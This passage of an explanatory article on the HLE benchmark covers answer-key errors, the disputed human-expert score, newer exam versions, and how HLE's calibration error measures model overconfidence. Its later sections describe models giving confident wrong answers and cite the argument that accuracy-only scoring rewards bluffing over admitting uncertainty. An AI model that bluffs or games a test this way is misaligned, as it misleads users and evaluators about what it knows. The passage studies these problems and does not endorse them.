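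The calculation also doesn't predict what a model would score on a corrected exam. With f at 26% and m at 8.3%, Grok 4.1 Fast's original score of 19.9% implies an accuracy of about 24% on sound questions. It scored 29.0% on HLE-Verified because the faulty questions, once corrected, were easier than the others.

No score up to March 2026 was close enough to the ceiling for errors in the answer key to be the main obstacle. Those errors matter more now that Claude Opus 5.5 has scored 61.4%, in October 2026. That score would mean an accuracy of 73% on sound questions if f, the share of unsound questions, is 15.4%, and 88% if f is 30%. A score well above the true ceiling would be a warning sign, because a model could score that high only by reproducing wrong answers in the key.

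### The claim that human experts score 90%

The main text and Methods of the *Nature* article report no human score on HLE, although articles about the exam often state that human experts score about 90%. The organisers had students solve samples of the exam, but published only the rate of disagreement with the answer key after discussions with the question writers. That rate does not measure how many questions a person can answer unaided.

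The origin of the claim is unclear. It may come from confusion with MMLU, an older multiple-choice test whose creators estimated expert accuracy at about 90%. Someone may also have subtracted the organisers' 15.4% disagreement rate from 100%, mistaken the remaining 84.6% for a human score and rounded it up.

The 90% figure is hard to believe in any case. No one person could answer 90% of an exam that covers more than a hundred subjects, so the figure could only describe experts who each answered questions in their own field. If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong, even experts who answered every question correctly would score only 84.6%. They could reach 90% only if the true error rate was 10% or less, or if they made the same mistakes as the question writers.

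A proper human baseline would require specialists who had not written the questions, a fixed time limit, and clear rules about books and web search. It would be expensive, since each question might need a different specialist. Without such a baseline, readers can't tell from a model's HLE score whether the model is better or worse than a human expert.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

In the *Nature* article, the organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a separate copy of the exam that they would keep updating with corrections and new questions. They intend it to replace the original once models reach the "noise ceiling", where errors in the answer key prevent further gains. They already had thousands of new questions, received after they reopened the submission platform following the exam's release, and had used some of them to build a second private set.

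The Center for AI Safety released the current version of HLE-Rolling on 17 September 2026. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, it follows a year of cleaning based on internal checks and comments from outside experts. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones that they had kept private. Corrections usually raise scores, while harder questions lower them. A score on HLE-Rolling is therefore not comparable with one on the original exam, and it should be reported with the date of the version.

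HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions are split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. This probably gives knowledge more weight than in the original exam, where mathematics alone makes up 41% of the questions. Artificial Analysis, which now uses HLE-Diamond in place of the original, gives each model one attempt per question without tools. The result counts for 10% of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. The ceilings calculated above don't apply to HLE-Diamond, because its share of wrong answer keys may differ from that of the original exam.

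HLE-Diamond has fewer questions than the original exam, so its scores are less precise. On the leaderboard that Scale Labs published in October 2026, the top three scores were 60.6 ± 3.0, 55.0 ± 3.1 and 53.2 ± 3.1. Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.6-point gap between first and second place, but it could explain the 1.8-point gap between second and third. Near 50%, two models have to be about 4.4 points apart on HLE-Diamond before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, compared with 2.8 points on the original exam.

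## How confident the models were when wrong

HLE's calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, is 0 when the two match and can rise to 100. It fell from 89 for GPT-4o to 50 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of that fall follows automatically from higher accuracy. Google's models seem to have been as confident in 2026 as they were earlier, when nearly all their answers were wrong.

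### How the calibration error works

A well-calibrated model gets half of its answers right when it states 50% confidence, and nine in ten right when it states 90%. To measure how far a model is from this, the official code sorts its answers by stated confidence and divides them into groups of about 100. For each group, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy. It then squares the gaps, averages them with each group weighted by its size, and takes the square root:

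calibration error = √( Σ (n / N) × (average confidence − accuracy)² )

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 200 answers and gets 20% of them right, a gap of 70 points. On another 100 answers it states 50% confidence and gets 10% right, a gap of 40 points. The calibration error is √(2/3 × 70² + 1/3 × 40²), or 61.6. This is slightly above the average gap of 60 because squaring gives the larger gap extra weight. Squaring also removes the sign, so confidence that is 40 points too low produces the same error as confidence that is 40 points too high.

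If the model in the example had stated no confidence on its 100 less certain answers, the judge model would have recorded 100% for each. The gap between confidence and accuracy on those answers would then have grown from 40 to 90 points, and the calibration error from 61.6 to 77.2. The published results don't show how many replies left out a confidence figure, so a high error could come partly from replies in the wrong format.

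Under this formula, the error is at least the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. Scale's published figures are slightly below that minimum. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives o1 an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8.0%, so its error should be at least 85, but the paper reports 83. The code may leave the most confident group out of the sum while still counting it in the total, which would give 85 × √(2,400 / 2,500), or 83.3. The discrepancy is under three points for all four models tested, too small to affect the comparisons below.

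### How much of the fall comes from higher accuracy

A model that states 95% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 95 minus its accuracy. The error is 90 points at 5% accuracy and 50 points at 45%. It falls by 40 points even though the model's stated confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

If a model is overconfident throughout, adding its accuracy to its calibration error therefore gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. This estimate is one to three points too low for the four OpenAI models whose average confidence Scale published. The table gives the estimate for models from three developers. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Scale's main board, and most of the others come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

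| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8 | 75 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 57 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |

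The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are from February 2026. Claude's accuracy is inferred from the November leaderboard, where only one row has an error of 46.

From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the calibration error fell by 38 points while accuracy rose by 41. Higher accuracy explains the whole fall, since the estimated confidence went up slightly. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was about 96%, its average confidence on wrong answers was at least 92%. Even if it stated 100% on every correct answer, those answers would contribute only 45.9 points to the average, and the other 50 or so would have to come from the 54.1% of answers that were wrong.

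OpenAI's models stated less confidence in their answers between o1 and GPT-5. Their calibration error fell by 33 points, 17 from higher accuracy and about 16 from lower stated confidence. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the error fell by 38 points, about 30 from higher accuracy and 8 from lower stated confidence.

### Models with similar accuracy

Comparing models with nearly equal accuracy removes most of this effect. On Scale's main board in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 21.64% and a calibration error of 72. OpenAI's o3 at its "high" setting, which Han and colleagues tested in April, had an accuracy of 20.32% and a calibration error of 34. o3's stated confidence averaged 55%, against an estimated 94% for Gemini.

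Han and colleagues then checked whether o3's confidence was informative or merely lower. They replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100 and recalculated the error. The last column below gives the lowest average confidence each model could have stated on its wrong answers, calculated the same way as for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Average confidence (%) | Calibration error | Error with random confidence | Minimum average confidence when wrong (%) |
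|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93 | 83 | 45 | 92 |
| o3-mini (text-only subset) | 96 | 80 | 42 | 95 |
| o4-mini | 77 | 57 | 39 | 72 |
| o3 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 44 |

Three of the models did far worse than random numbers, and o3 did about as well as random numbers. o3's stated confidence was spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, and when Han and colleagues sorted its answers into ten confidence bands, they saw no clear link between confidence and accuracy.

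A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence figures. A model with 20% accuracy could state 20% confidence on every question and get an error close to zero without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Han and colleagues also gave the models GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems that they solve almost perfectly. o3 got 96.7% right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, for a calibration error of 24, while the other three models had errors of 3 or 4. When the prompt also asked for an explanation of the confidence figure, o3's average confidence rose to 90% and its error fell to 9, although it never gave the explanation. A small change of wording can greatly change the calibration error with almost no change in accuracy, and HLE uses only one wording.

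The models adjusted somewhat to difficulty, since all four were less confident on HLE than on GSM8k. But o1's confidence dropped only from 100% to 93%, while its accuracy dropped from 96.4% to 8.0%.

In 2026, models with similar accuracy still differed widely in calibration error. On the text-only questions, Zhai and colleagues measured a calibration error of 56 for Gemini 3 Pro, at 40.4% accuracy, and 40 for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.0%. In November, the main board that Phan and colleagues describe had entries with accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% and calibration errors of 20 and 51. The model with an error of 20 must have stated much lower confidence on average, but the board doesn't show whether it was also better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

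The Brier score, another common measure, takes into account how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the result, 1 for right or 0 for wrong. A model that always states 20% confidence and is right 20% of the time has a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A model with the same accuracy that states 100% on its correct answers and 0% on the rest scores a perfect 0. The HLE calibration error would be about zero for both.

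*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score on a different set of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the 15 models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 with 70.5% accuracy. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The questions were much easier than HLE's, but Claude again did better than Gemini on confidence.

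### Does the calibration error measure hallucination?

The organisers report the figure because a model facing questions it mostly can't answer should recognise its uncertainty. In the preprint, Phan and colleagues call confident wrong answers "indicative of confabulation/hallucination", meaning that the model produces plausible falsehoods. On the leaderboard page, they rank models by accuracy but stress that calibration is also important. They treat calibration errors above 80 with accuracy below 10% as strong evidence of hallucination. The corresponding passage in *Nature* makes the point about uncertainty without using the word "hallucination".

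Kalai, Nachum and colleagues object in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that calibration error doesn't count false statements. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 0, while one that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have an error of 100. They add that users may ignore a low confidence figure, so withholding a doubtful answer can be better than giving it with a warning.

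No leading model comes close to either extreme. Because o1 got 92% of the questions wrong and stated at least 92% confidence on average in those answers, it was plainly producing confident falsehoods. That conclusion rests on its accuracy and average confidence, since calibration error alone doesn't show whether a model was too confident or too modest, or how often it was wrong.

Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, mainly criticise the use of accuracy as a measure. On HLE, "I don't know" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model scores best by always guessing. Of the ten influential tests Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that developers who optimise models for tests without such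 credit teach them to bluff.

HLE's calibration error doesn't remove this incentive, because it doesn't affect a model's rank. It can even penalise an honest reply. If a model writes "I don't know" without stating its confidence, the judge model's instructions lead it to record a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that the test would state in each question: answer only if you are more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

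p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so guessing below the threshold no longer pays.

With t at 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. GPT-5, with 25.3% right and 74.7% wrong, would score −49.4 out of 100 if it still answered every question. A model that attempted only 30 of 100 questions and got 20 right would score +10, even though its ordinary HLE accuracy would be lower than GPT-5's. GPT-5 would presumably also decline some questions under this rule, so its existing results don't show how well it would do.

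### Confidence on faulty questions

Errors in the exam also raise the calibration error, because a model can be confident and right but marked wrong. If 15.4% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly and always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 15.4.

The corrections in HLE-Verified lowered the calibration error of every model in the results table. Zhai and colleagues give these figures for the text-only questions:

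| Model | Error, original exam | Error, HLE-Verified | Fall in error | Rise in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 49 | 7 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 36 | 9 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 46 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 73 | 63 | 10 | 9.1 |

Each model's error fell by about as much as its accuracy rose, as one would expect if the models stated about the same confidence as before but had more answers marked right. On the questions whose statement or answer changed, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28 while its accuracy rose by 38 points.

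Zhai and colleagues also asked whether a model's confidence could help find faulty questions. For questions with errors in the statement, such as a missing condition or a contradiction, they compared each model's confidence before and after the repair. Average confidence rose by 1.83 to 11.08 points after the repair, depending on the model, so low confidence was a sign of a faulty statement.

Low confidence is probably a weak sign that a question is faulty. The rise of a few points after repair is small compared with the normal spread of confidence on HLE, where a model may be unsure simply because a question is hard. Adding accuracy and calibration error suggests that GPT-5.2's average confidence was about 77% on the faulty questions before repair and 78% on the whole exam. Zhai and colleagues compared the same questions before and after repair, and didn't test how many faulty questions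 a search for low confidence would find.

This experiment doesn't cover well-posed questions with a wrong answer key. A model never sees the key, so a mistake there can't affect its confidence. Confidence could still help find such mistakes if several independently trained models gave the same answer with high confidence and that answer differed from the key. Experts would have to check each case, since models can make the same mistake.
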